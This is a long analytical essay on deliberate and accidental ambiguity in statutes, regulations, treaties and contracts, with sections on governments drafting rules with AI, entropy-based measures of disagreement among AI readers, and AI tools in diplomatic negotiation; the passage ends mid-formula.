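Lawmakers sometimes leave wording unclear on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. A text with several meanings is easier to pass because each side can vote for the meaning it prefers, and open wording can adapt to circumstances nobody foresaw. The Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts "in restraint of trade", still governs industries that did not exist when Congress passed it. A third reason is to delegate decisions.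 The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires standards based on the "best system of emission reduction" and leaves the choice of system to the Environmental Protection Agency.

When legislators compromise by leaving a law unclear, the loss can fall on someone who had no part in the compromise. When the US Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, its members could not agree on whether the new right to damages covered pending lawsuits, so they left the matter unclear. Barbara Landgraf, who had suffered sexual harassment at work, had an appeal pending at the time. In 1994 the Supreme Court decided that the new right did not apply to her case, and she got no damages.

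It is less clear that ambiguity wins wide support. Dong and colleagues expected ambiguous statements to attract broader agreement, but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. If anything, ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. But people commenting on proposals don't have to reach a deal by a deadline, as legislators may, so this doesn't show that ambiguity fails in a parliament.

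An AI system asked to make a bill clearer could remove a deliberately vague phrase that the bill needed in order to pass. The opposite mistake is probably harder to notice. The system could write a vague phrase because laws often contain one, and a court might later treat the phrase as a deliberate choice to leave the matter to the agency.

### How a judge decides that a law is ambiguous

Lenity and Kisor both apply only if the judge finds the text ambiguous, so a judge can decide the case by finding ambiguity or declining to. Garner observes in *Ambiguity in Law* that judges constantly talk about ambiguity but seldom find the text before them ambiguous.

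Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani studied this judgment in *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). According to the abstract, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, calling a text ambiguous can mean that the judge is uncertain about its meaning, or that ordinary readers of English would disagree about it. A judge may feel certain about a text even when ordinary readers would disagree about its meaning.

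"Ambiguity About Ambiguity" reports a survey of nearly 1,000 law students about disputed statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers when they were asked whether a statute was ambiguous in their own minds, but not when they were asked whether ordinary readers would be likely to agree on its meaning.

Judges have more experience than law students and may be better at resisting their preferences. But if they have the same bias, a judge who thinks $40,000 is a fair fine for ignoring 40 sets of brakes will tend to find "each violation" clear and deny the carrier the benefit of lenity. Judges could easily improve on this by asking how other people would read the rule.

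### Governments that draft with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Gemini, Google's AI model. A presenter at a demonstration the month before had told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

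During the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One attendee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that binds people. The presenter also dismissed most of what goes into preambles, the explanations published with each rule, as "word salad", though courts often read preambles to interpret unclear rules.

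The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* reports that the United Arab Emirates created a Regulatory Intelligence Office and expected AI to cut the time needed to make laws by up to 70%. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a live digital model of the country's laws that tracks their effects, proposes amendments and connects to enforcement and the courts. A system like this could find an unclear phrase soon after it causes trouble, but frequent amendments would make it harder for people to know which version of a law binds them.

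Doubts about the American approach grew during 2026. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reported former federal officials' warnings that courts might overturn actions linked to AI. The officials have a point, because an American agency must give reasons for a rule, and a court can set aside the whole rule if the reasons are poor. The people the rule protects then lose much more than they would from one unfavourable reading of it.

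### Who checks the text

In its announcement, the Emirati government describes AI as an assistant to legislators and says people remain the decision-makers "at every critical point". The announcement doesn't cover who should bear the loss if those people approve an unclear text.

The US Department of Transportation's procedures, which took effect in May 2026, are more specific about review. In each part of the department that makes rules, a Regulatory Quality Officer checks drafts for plain language, technical soundness and general quality. Lawyers check that each draft is legally sound, several of the Secretary's offices comment, and the Secretary approves the result. These steps are the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the draft.

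Nobody in this chain has the job of looking for second meanings, and plain language doesn't rule them out. "The fine is $1,000 for each violation" is very plain but can still be read in more than one way. The procedures also contain a version of the "30 days" problem. One sentence generally limits on-site investigations to "10 business days" and then gives staff "30 days" to decide whether to act, without specifying business or calendar days. The contrast suggests calendar days, but a firm under investigation could dispute that reading.

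Reviewers may also have too little time. Offices in the department normally have seven calendar days to comment on a draft. ProPublica found that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, though the official was talking about AI in general, not about drafting rules.

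The drafting history may also be incomplete. The US National Archives advised agencies in August that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). If an agency doesn't keep its prompts and early drafts, a court may be unable to tell whether an official chose the words "each violation" or merely left them in the AI's draft.

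No government seems to have adopted a rule on who bears the risk of ambiguity in a law that AI drafted. The ordinary doctrines therefore apply, and none of them depends on who wrote the first draft.

### Testing a rule before anyone has to obey it

An agency could use AI to look for disagreement before it publishes a rule. He and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, but they tested it on rules for AI systems, not on laws. Their work appeared in a PNAS collection that Ho, Nyarko and colleagues introduced in *At the boundary* (2026).

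The method gives a panel of AI models the same rule and the same situation, and asks each whether the rule was followed. If a share *p* of the panel answers yes, the disagreement is the entropy of the answers:

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

D is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve readers, an 11–1 split gives about 0.41. The rule's score is the average of D over many situations.

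Luxi He and colleagues had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed less when the researchers told all five to interpret the rule in the same way, for example narrowly, although this worked better for some rules than for others.

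Next, they had a small model rewrite the five rules that caused the most disagreement among twelve simulated readers. Each reader was the same model, instructed to follow a different method of legal interpretation. On 5,000 new conversations, average disagreement fell below 0.10 for every rule, from a range of 0.27 to 0.41. For example, the rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.41, while a rewritten version requiring the response to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" scored 0.03.

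One reason for caution is that the second version doesn't look much clearer to a human reader. A rewrite can also change what the rule requires. One original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only required it not to "promote or condone" it. A response that never mentions torture might break the original rule but can't break the revised one. Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the ones the researchers selected. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intention, as He and colleagues accept, and Ho and colleagues list this among the open problems.

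For legislation, measuring disagreement is probably more useful than rewriting the text to reduce it. If an agency had tested the trailer rule on a few hundred invented cases, including a carrier that misses one report for a large fleet, the panel would probably have split, and an official could have chosen how to count violations. An official should make that choice rather than a model, because minimising disagreement does not favour the fair answer over the harsh one.

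All five models also tended to read rules broadly unless told otherwise. If an agency used such a model to decide whether firms had broken its rules, the model might lean towards finding violations, whereas lenity favours reading unclear rules narrowly.

### The $40,000 fine under each rule

The table assumes that both readings of "each violation" remain reasonable after the court has considered the usual evidence.

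| Rule | What the court asks | What the carrier pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lenity, if it covers civil fines | Is the rule still ambiguous? | $1,000 |
| Fair notice | Could the carrier have known that the agency counts trailers? | $1,000 if not, but later carriers may pay per trailer |
| Auer deference, before 2019 | Is the agency's reading plainly wrong? | $40,000 |
| Kisor, if the agency first gave its reading in court | Does the reading qualify for deference? | The court chooses, because it does not |
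| Kisor, if the agency had published an expert reading | Does the reading qualify for deference? | Probably $40,000 |
| *Loper Bright*, if the words are in the statute | Which reading is best? | Whichever the court chooses |

Lenity and deference can apply to the same words, and courts have not settled which comes first. If lenity is one of the usual tools of interpretation, a court uses it before deferring, and no ambiguity remains for the agency to resolve. Justice Scalia argued in 2014 that courts should not defer to agencies on laws that carry criminal penalties, because only the legislature may define crimes.

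AI drafting weakens one of the main arguments for deference, which Kagan put this way in *Kisor*: "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author." If Gemini wrote "each violation" and no official thought about how to count violations, the agency has no original meaning to report, and its later reading is a new decision. The argument from expertise still holds, because the agency knows more than a judge about brakes. That expertise is a reason to let the agency set the rule for the future, but it doesn't justify collecting $39,000 more for past conduct.

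AI also makes it easier for the agency to test a rule in advance and correct it afterwards. If a department can really prepare a draft in 30 days, it loses little by accepting the lower fine and amending the rule, and the public goes without the stricter version for only a few months.

The carrier may also have AI, which might have detected both readings when the agency published the draft for comment. The agency could then argue that the carrier should have asked which reading was correct, as a bidder for a government contract must ask about an obvious ambiguity. But a bidder chooses to bid and can expect an answer before setting a price, while the carrier must obey the rule even if the agency never answers. Even a carrier that knows the rule has two readings may not know which one the agency will enforce.

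## Deliberate ambiguity in treaties and commercial deals

The ambiguity in "30 days" and "each violation" was accidental, but negotiators sometimes choose ambiguous wording deliberately because a clear sentence would force one side to give way, and that side would rather have no agreement. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity when it makes an agreement possible. People often credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state in the mid-1970s (Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai, 2015, *Constructive Ambiguity*).

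Joel Singer, a lawyer who negotiated for Israel in the 1990s, describes deliberate ambiguity as a last step. According to Law for Palestine's summary of his paper, negotiators first remove differences that are only about language. They then compromise on substance, using words that both sides understand the same way. For the few issues still left, they sometimes adopt a text that both can accept because it can mean two different things.

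### When both sides see the second meaning

In the delivery case, neither firm noticed that "30 days" had two meanings, so a court can ask which one they would probably have chosen. That question would have no useful answer if both firms had noticed and each had rejected the other's meaning.

Pehar's *Diplomatic Ambiguity* describes how ambiguity becomes deception when one party knows that a clause has two meanings, while the other sees only one and signs in the belief that they agree. If the first party later insists on the meaning its partner missed, the partner can't prove that reading wrong. The political scientist Fred Iklé thought Stalin had used the 1945 Yalta agreement on Poland in this way. But Pehar cites an American ambassador's recollection that President Roosevelt knew about the ambiguities at Yalta and accepted them, so it can be hard to tell deception from a bad bargain.

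"Strategic ambiguity" in foreign policy differs from deliberate ambiguity in an agreed text. The United States, for example, has long avoided stating whether it would defend Taiwan from an attack. This is silence about its own intentions, and there is no signed text for another state to enforce. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the former Soviet region, summarises an article that advises governments to practise ambiguity with their counterparts rather than alone, because one-sided ambiguity makes states less predictable.

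### "Territories" in Resolution 242

In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. That November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". It isn't a treaty, and lawyers dispute how far it is binding, but Israel's later peace treaties with Egypt and Jordan refer to it.

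The dispute is about a missing "the", and ordinary English supports either side. A notice to move "cars parked in the loading bay" applies to all of them, but a museum that returns "paintings looted in the war" may be returning only some.

The omission was deliberate. Lynk's *Conceived in Law* traces the wording through several drafts, and some earlier ones required withdrawal from "all the" territories. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, checked an American draft and insisted that it contain neither word. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, took his withdrawal clause from that draft and balanced it with a preamble that rejects "the acquisition of territory by war". According to Israel's UN ambassador, Caradon tried to put "the" back, but the Americans and Israelis refused. Caradon then pointed the Israelis to the loose wording and the Arab governments to the preamble when he lobbied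 them.

The UN Security Council's record of the debate, *Mideast situation* (1967), shows that everyone present knew about the two readings. Before the vote, India's delegate said that the text required withdrawal from "all the territories" and listed them. The Soviet delegate agreed. Eban replied that the negotiators had deliberately left such words out to avoid prejudicing anyone's position. France's delegate pointed out that the French version, which has equal authority, uses "des territoires occupés", where "des" would normally mean "from the". Caradon called the wording clear, but added that all the delegations had their own interpretations.

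Lynk argues for full withdrawal, based on the preamble, the French text and the speeches. The preamble is his best evidence because it is part of what the Council adopted. The speeches are weaker evidence because each delegate spoke only for one government, and Eban's speech is in the same record as India's.

Egypt recovered Sinai after its 1979 treaty with Israel. Lynk wrote in 2007 that Sinai was the only one of the five territories returned in full under the resolution, and that the ambiguity had let Israel claim compliance while building settlements on the rest.

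### "Acknowledges" in the Shanghai Communiqué

In 1972 President Nixon visited China, although the United States still recognised the rival government in Taiwan. The two sides ended the visit with a joint statement, which was not a treaty. In the passage on Taiwan, reproduced in the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013), the United States "acknowledges" that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" consider Taiwan part of one China, and "does not challenge that position".

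To acknowledge a claim can mean to accept it or just to note that someone has made it. On a close reading, the American side accepted only that Chinese people held this view. "Does not challenge" goes a little further but still falls short of agreement. An apparent earlier draft, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*, used the more reserved phrase "takes note of that position".

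China had reasons to read the passage generously. According to PBS, the Americans privately assured Premier Zhou Enlai that they intended to open full diplomatic relations as soon as possible. The Watergate scandal delayed this until 1979, when a second communiqué repeated the word "acknowledges". The commentary *China-US recognition* explains that the Chinese version used *chengren*, which is close to "recognise", and that the Americans later said they had missed the nuance. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the Senate that the United States considered the English text binding.

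Each government kept its own reading, and trade and diplomacy between them grew for decades. But the question is still open. In September 2026 Xi Jinping publicly pressed the United States to "oppose" Taiwan's independence (Gan and Jiang, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, 2026). The Biden administration had said only that it did "not support" independence. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said that American policy had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). In November China's state news agency reported that President Trump had used the older phrase, "does not support". *Trump Xi Taiwan* (Outlook India, 2026) explains the difference between the two phrases.

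Taiwan signed neither communiqué, yet it would probably lose most if Washington adopted Beijing's reading.

### Disarmament in the Good Friday Agreement

The 1998 Good Friday Agreement set up a Northern Ireland government shared between unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. The hardest issue was when the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other armed groups would give up their weapons. The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament within two years of the referendums on the agreement, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement".

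Unionists could treat the two years as a deadline. Sinn Féin, the party allied with the IRA, could answer that its promise to use "any influence" committed it to an effort, not a result. Republicans could also argue from the words "overall settlement" that the weapons would be given up only as the rest of the agreement took effect. The text did not clearly make disarmament a condition for Sinn Féin's ministers to take office. This worried the unionist leader David Trimble, so Tony Blair, the British prime minister, gave him a letter stating that in Blair's view disarmament should begin "straight away", though the letter did not bind Sinn Féin.

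Unionists delayed the shared government until December 1999. Britain suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The IRA first put weapons out of use in October 2001, after the deadline, and inspectors confirmed in September 2005 that it had finished. By then, Trimble's party had lost its lead among unionists to a party that had opposed the agreement. But the IRA didn't return to war, and that party entered a government with Sinn Féin in 2007.

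### Two versions of the Treaty of Wuchale

One of the most damaging ambiguities of this kind came from a conflict between two clear sentences. In 1889 Italy and Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic, and declared both versions official. Under the Amharic version of article 17, Menelik *could* use Italy's help in dealing with other powers, while under the Italian version he *consented* to use it. Italy told the European powers that Ethiopia was now its protectorate.

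Menelik rejected that reading and later renounced the treaty. Italy invaded and lost decisively at Adwa in 1896, then recognised Ethiopia's independence. Historians disagree about whether the Italian negotiator deceived Menelik or the translation was careless. Either way, Menelik had not knowingly accepted a text with two meanings, so this was not a case of constructive ambiguity.

### Agreement now, dispute later or never

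The main argument for deliberate ambiguity is that the parties get the benefits of an agreement before they have settled everything, and may never need to settle the rest. Ambiguity also helps leaders handle opposition at home. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* found that Israel and Jordan used several kinds of deliberate ambiguity in the water provisions of their peace treaty, some of which defused opposition by letting each government present the treaty differently to its own public. However, the treaty had no clear rule for sharing water during a shortage, and the two governments quarrelled over deliveries during a 1999 drought before settling the matter.

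Postponing a dispute helps most when time will bring new information. Ben-Shahar's *'Agreeing to Disagree'* (2004) explains this with a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational people have the same starting beliefs and know each other's opinions, each should treat the other's opinion as evidence, and they should end up agreeing. A lasting disagreement must therefore come from different starting beliefs or from information they can't credibly share. If the cause is unshared information, further talks can resolve the disagreement.

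Northern Ireland fits this fairly well. Unionists didn't trust the IRA's intentions, and only its conduct over several years could change their minds. Kosovo in 1999 was a harder case, because its Albanian majority wanted independence and Serbia wanted to keep the province. No information would have made those aims compatible.

The failed Rambouillet talks on Kosovo also show how ambiguity can favour one side. Under the final draft, an international meeting would decide after three years how to reach a settlement, partly "on the basis of the will of the people". The mediators had refused the Albanian delegation's request for the word "referendum". Pehar reports that the United States privately assured the Albanians that the phrase meant a referendum. Another article gave the foreign head of the civilian mission the final say on what the civilian provisions meant. Serbia could keep its own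 reading but had little reason to expect that reading to prevail. It rejected the draft, and NATO began bombing on 24 March.

Pehar thinks the American negotiators used the phrase to get a Serbian refusal that would justify military action. This motive is hard to establish because Serbia had other objections, including to foreign troops. But the article on interpretation matters whatever the motive, because an ambiguous text is much less useful to a party if its opponent's ally will decide what the text means.

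The psychologist Herbert Kelman, whom Pehar quotes, accepted that ambiguities had made the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestinians possible. But he thought they favoured the stronger party, which was better placed to resolve them its own way.

Strength in this sense often means already holding what is in dispute. Israel held the territories in 1967, so an unclear duty to withdraw left it in possession. The ambiguity was more evenly balanced in Northern Ireland because each side could withhold something the other wanted. The IRA could keep its weapons, and unionists could refuse to share power.

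It is hard to judge from such cases whether ambiguity makes peace last, because negotiators use it in the worst disputes, where a clear text might also have failed or never have existed. The article that PONARS Eurasia summarises cites both the agreement on German reunification and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine as examples of useful ambiguity. Germany has remained united, but Russia abandoned the Minsk agreements in 2022 and invaded Ukraine. Pehar argues in *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?* that the conflict over meaning ends only if the parties later develop shared beliefs. If so, the value of an ambiguous clause depends on how the parties use the time it gives them.

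### How treaty law resolves ambiguity

States can't usually be taken to court without their consent, so many of these disputes never reach a judge. When one does, the judge starts with the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Under article 31, the court reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. It also considers how the parties have since applied the treaty, if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. If the result is still ambiguous, article 32 lets the court look at the drafting history. That history often helps when the ambiguity was careless, but when it was deliberate, a good record may just prove that the parties never agreed.

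Article 33 covers treaties in several languages. Unless the parties have chosen one version to prevail, all the official versions have equal authority, and the court presumes that they mean the same. If the usual rules of interpretation don't resolve a difference, the court adopts the meaning that best reconciles the versions. If this rule had existed in 1889, it would have favoured Menelik, because "consents to use" can describe a permission as well as a duty, while "could use" can hardly describe a duty. A similar approach favours full withdrawal under Resolution 242, because the English text allows either full or partial withdrawal and the French text mainly supports full withdrawal. But the International Court of Justice treats the Convention only as guidance when interpreting Security Council resolutions, and the Council had negotiated mainly over the English text.

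None of these articles contains a rule that courts should read an unclear term against its drafter. The best-known international decision to mention that rule, contra proferentem, is the *Brazilian Loans* case of 1929, which concerned bonds that Brazil had sold in France. Brazil had promised to repay them in francs, which had since lost much of their value. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Brazil owed gold francs, and noted that ambiguous instruments should be read against the party that put them forward. Investors had bought the bonds without negotiating the terms, so the bonds resembled a standard-form contract far more than a negotiated treaty.

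Another default rule in international law resolves doubts in favour of the state whose sovereignty a treaty would limit. It puts the loss on the state claiming a right, much as the burden of proof does in a contract case. Courts now give it little weight. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica use a river belonging to Nicaragua "con objetos de comercio", which can mean "with goods for trade" or "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua argued for the narrower reading, which would have excluded tourist boats. In 2009 the International Court of Justice accepted that courts should not presume limits on sovereignty, but refused to read the treaty narrowly for that reason alone. It ruled that Costa Rica could carry tourists.

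The sovereignty rule also fails when both sides have sovereignty at stake. Under Resolution 242, the narrow reading of Israel's duty to withdraw would limit its neighbours' control over their own land.

### Treaties that one side wrote

The rule that ambiguity is read against the drafter matters much more in treaties between governments and indigenous peoples. American officials wrote their treaties with Native American tribes in English, which most of the tribes' leaders could not read. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899) the Supreme Court held that courts must therefore read these treaties as the tribes would naturally have understood them. Courts resolve any remaining doubts in the tribes' favour.

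Courts still decide cases by this rule. In an 1855 treaty, the Yakama gave up about ten million acres in what is now Washington State and kept the right to travel on public highways "in common with" American citizens. The state later taxed a Yakama company for bringing in fuel by road. The state thought the phrase gave the Yakama the same rights as everybody else, and so the same duty to pay taxes. Records of the negotiations suggested that the Yakama had understood the phrase as a right to take goods to market freely. In *Washington State Department of Licensing v. Cougar Den* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four.

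New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi, like the Treaty of Wuchale, differs between its two language versions. In the English version of 1840, Māori chiefs gave the British Crown "sovereignty". In the Māori version, which nearly all of them signed, they gave it *kawanatanga*, or governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, full authority as chiefs. A missionary working for the British had translated the text overnight. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims, has cited contra proferentem as a reason to prefer the Māori version, and concluded in 2014 that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up sovereignty. Most of its findings do not bind the government. Politicians still argue over the treaty, and in April 2025 parliament voted down a bill to define its principles.

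These treaties meet the conditions that justify the rule in consumer contracts. One side chose the words, the other could not check them, and the drafter was best placed to avoid the ambiguity. The sponsors of Resolution 242 had no such advantage over the governments they negotiated with.

### Contracts left open on purpose

Firms also sign agreements that leave open terms they could not settle. Ben-Shahar's example is a landlord and a tenant who agree on everything but the rent, when similar properties rent for $3,000 to $5,000 a month. The table shows the rent under three default rules if the landlord wrote the contract.

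| Default rule | When Ben-Shahar thinks it fits | Rent if the tenant sues to enforce the lease | Rent if the landlord sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical market term | The parties wanted to save drafting costs | About $4,000 | About $4,000 |
| Contra proferentem | The landlord caused the vagueness and could have fixed it cheaply | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| The term most favourable to the defendant | The parties tried to agree, failed, and left the term open | $5,000 | $3,000 |

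The last rule, Ben-Shahar's proposal, requires whoever wants to enforce the deal to accept the best terms the other side could reasonably have hoped for. The defendant then has little ground for complaint, because no court has imposed a compromise the defendant had refused. A California court did something similar in *Ontario Downs v. Lauppe* (1961). A seller had agreed to sell 16 of 450 acres without specifying which, then tried to withdraw. The court let the buyer enforce the sale, but only for land the seller chose.

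Ben-Shahar's rule works better for a deal that the parties have not yet performed than for a dispute about money afterwards. Suppose the two firms in the delivery case had left "30 days" open on purpose. If the buyer has paid in full and sues for the late fee, the court counts working days and the buyer gets nothing. If the buyer has instead held back €20,000 and the supplier sues for it, the court counts calendar days and the buyer keeps the money. The result depends on who holds the money, just as possession often decides disputes between states.

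An open term is sometimes better than a precise one, even in the long run. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, study clauses that let a buyer abandon the purchase of a company after a "material adverse change" in its business. The parties could easily set a numerical trigger instead, such as a given fall in the share price, but share prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the company's health. Choi and Triantis argue that the expense of litigating a vague clause can be useful, because the seller knows the state of its business and will sue only if it expects to win.

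Suppose the buyer walks away, and the seller can bring a lawsuit that costs $3 million and gains it $10 million if it wins. A seller with a sound business and an 80% chance of winning expects to gain $5 million, so it sues. A seller whose business has collapsed, with a 20% chance, expects to lose $1 million, so it doesn't. Both would sue if the lawsuit cost $1 million, and neither would if it cost $9 million. The clause therefore works only within a range of litigation costs, and cheaper litigation could make it less useful.

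*More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2023) gives another reason to leave terms out of a contract. A term that covers one event prevents arguments if that event occurs, but it also gives the parties a reference point that can make renegotiation harder if something else happens.

These accounts assume that leaving a term open serves both sides. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) first asks drafters whether a vague term would give "you" a strategic advantage, and recommends vagueness if it would. That advice may be good for a client, but it describes the one-sided vagueness that contra proferentem is supposed to discourage.

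Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai study licences for patents, software or broadcasts negotiated between firms of similar strength, and want courts to tolerate ambiguity more on remote or minor matters than on the core of the deal. Diplomats do nearly the opposite. They leave open core matters such as the border, the weapons or the status of an island because they can't agree on them. Neighbouring states can't switch to another partner if the core terms stay unsettled, as a firm usually can.

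### Why punishing the drafter fits badly

A court that had to read Resolution 242 against its drafter would first have to decide who the drafter was. Britain sponsored the text but had no territory at stake. The United States supplied the withdrawal clause, and Israel insisted on leaving out "the". Caradon told the Council that the draft was "not a British text" and belonged to all its members. Even a rule like California's, which reads a text against whoever caused the uncertainty, would not help much, because Israel and the United States had blocked wording that required full withdrawal, and other governments would have blocked wording that allowed partial withdrawal.

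The usual reason for the rule, which is to make drafters write more clearly, doesn't apply either. Both sides knew about the ambiguity, and neither would make the concession needed to remove it. Penalising whoever wrote the compromise would discourage people from proposing compromises, and would give the other side a point it had failed to win in negotiations.

The same is true of contracts. Suppose the drafting record shows that the supplier's agent proposed "30 working days", the buyer's agent replied with "30 calendar days", and the supplier's agent then suggested "30 days" to close the deal. Under contra proferentem, the supplier would owe €20,000 because its agent suggested the compromise. It would be more sensible to find that the firms had not agreed on how to count the days, and to leave the loss with whichever firm needs that agreement to prove its claim.

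When only one side knew that the two readings conflicted, a court can rule against that side, whoever drafted the text. Duhl's *Conscious Ambiguity* discusses *United Rentals v. RAM Holdings* (2007), in which one clause of a merger agreement seemed to let the seller force the buyer to complete the purchase, while another seemed to limit the seller to a $100 million fee. The Delaware court found the evidence of a shared meaning inconclusive. It ruled for the buyer because the seller knew, or should have known, how the buyer understood the agreement and had not spoken up.

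A drafter could abuse an exception for joint ambiguity by claiming afterwards that the other side had known about the second meaning. The drafter should therefore have to prove that the other side knew, for example with a clearer draft that the other side rejected.

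## AI systems in negotiations between states

Diplomats use AI to prepare for talks, but there seems to be no public record of a treaty that AI agents negotiated. Tools that simulate negotiations exist mainly as demonstrations. AI can still affect a treaty's wording, because a negotiator who copies a sentence from an AI draft also copies any ambiguity in it.

### What diplomats use AI for

Diplomats already use AI to prepare briefing books, study their counterparts, take notes, test arguments and draft agreements between two countries, according to Slunkin's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. They often have to teach themselves how to use it. In 2023 Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write talking points for a meeting in Spain and found them "close enough to be scary" to the ones his department had sent. Slunkin gives no figures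 on how often diplomats use AI to draft agreements.

The best recent evidence comes from the UN climate talks, where the researcher Yi hyun Kang observed a 2026 session in Bonn and interviewed 17 people, including delegates, campaigners and AI developers. AIA NRW's *AI Use in International Climate Negotiations* reports Kang's finding that AI use is growing but has changed the talks only subtly so far. Some interviewees hoped AI would help poorer countries' delegations keep up, while others feared that unequal access would widen the gap. There were also worries that delegates would listen less carefully if software took the notes.

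African climate negotiators can use AGNES's *ClimateAction-AI*, an assistant that prepares briefs, interprets draft text and suggests short lines to say in the room. It is unclear how many use it. Of these tasks, interpreting draft text carries the most risk from ambiguity, because a delegate who sees only one reading of a clause may accept it without noticing that there is another.

In July 2025 in Bonn, negotiators from nine African countries tried a tool made by the start-up ComplexChaos. It combined ChatGPT with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements a group can agree on. The negotiators answered questions from the tool, which summarised their views and searched for common ground. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), participants reported that it cut coordination time by 60%,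 and 91% said it gave them insights they would otherwise have missed.

The figures are weak evidence that the tool works, because ComplexChaos's founders wrote that article and the figures come from feedback after the sessions. The trial did involve real negotiators preparing real positions, but they were trying to agree among themselves before they faced other countries, which is easier than finding words that two opposing governments will sign.

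### Simulated peace talks

The best-known demonstration is a simulator for a Russia-Ukraine peace agreement, built by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains the method. Users assemble a draft from 20 ready-made items, such as NATO membership for Ukraine or a Ukrainian promise not to seek it. Experts scored each item from 0 to 10 for how well it satisfies Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe, and for how willing each is to compromise on it. The simulator then shows whether the draft leaves any party so dissatisfied that it would probably abandon the talks, and highlights items that could help.

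AI plays a smaller part in negotiations between states than press coverage suggests. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reported that CSIS had trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position. According to CSIS, AI helped researchers find the 20 items in published peace plans, but people scored them. A related CSIS study, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, used a language model to summarise documents and explore possible settlements.

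The simulator can't test ambiguous wording, because each item has a fixed meaning. If no combination of items keeps all four parties in the talks, the simulator can't try a clause that Russia and Ukraine would read differently, although negotiators often turn to deliberate ambiguity at that point.

The Harvard Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft*, formerly called MOVE 37, is also at an early stage. The project is developing AI tools for negotiation. At a panel in February 2026, the team described plans for tools that would track countries' positions, test strategies and transcribe talks, but leave decisions to people. The center offered a briefing and demonstration that April. Researcher Charlie Posniak said such tools must cope with governments that deliberately misrepresent their positions, and that success is hard to define when many parties want different things (transcript in Digital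 Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*).

Mediators are cautious about AI too. Participants in a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. After the workshop, *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, recommended starting with a narrow pilot of a simulation tool. Slunkin expects that diplomats may one day practise against a virtual copy of their counterpart, or have two AI agents run thousands of negotiations to find the best moves.

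### Measuring ambiguity by disagreement

A government that wants to know whether AI makes treaties more or less ambiguous needs a way to measure ambiguity. In 2026 Dong and colleagues proposed DELTA, which treats a text as ambiguous to the extent that people disagree about how it applies to particular cases. DELTA resembles the entropy measure that He and colleagues used on rules for chatbots, but its raters represent people with different interests, whereas theirs represented different methods of legal interpretation.

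Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the text permit it, and does the text prohibit it? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rater's judgment is

x = (permits + 1 − prohibits) / 2

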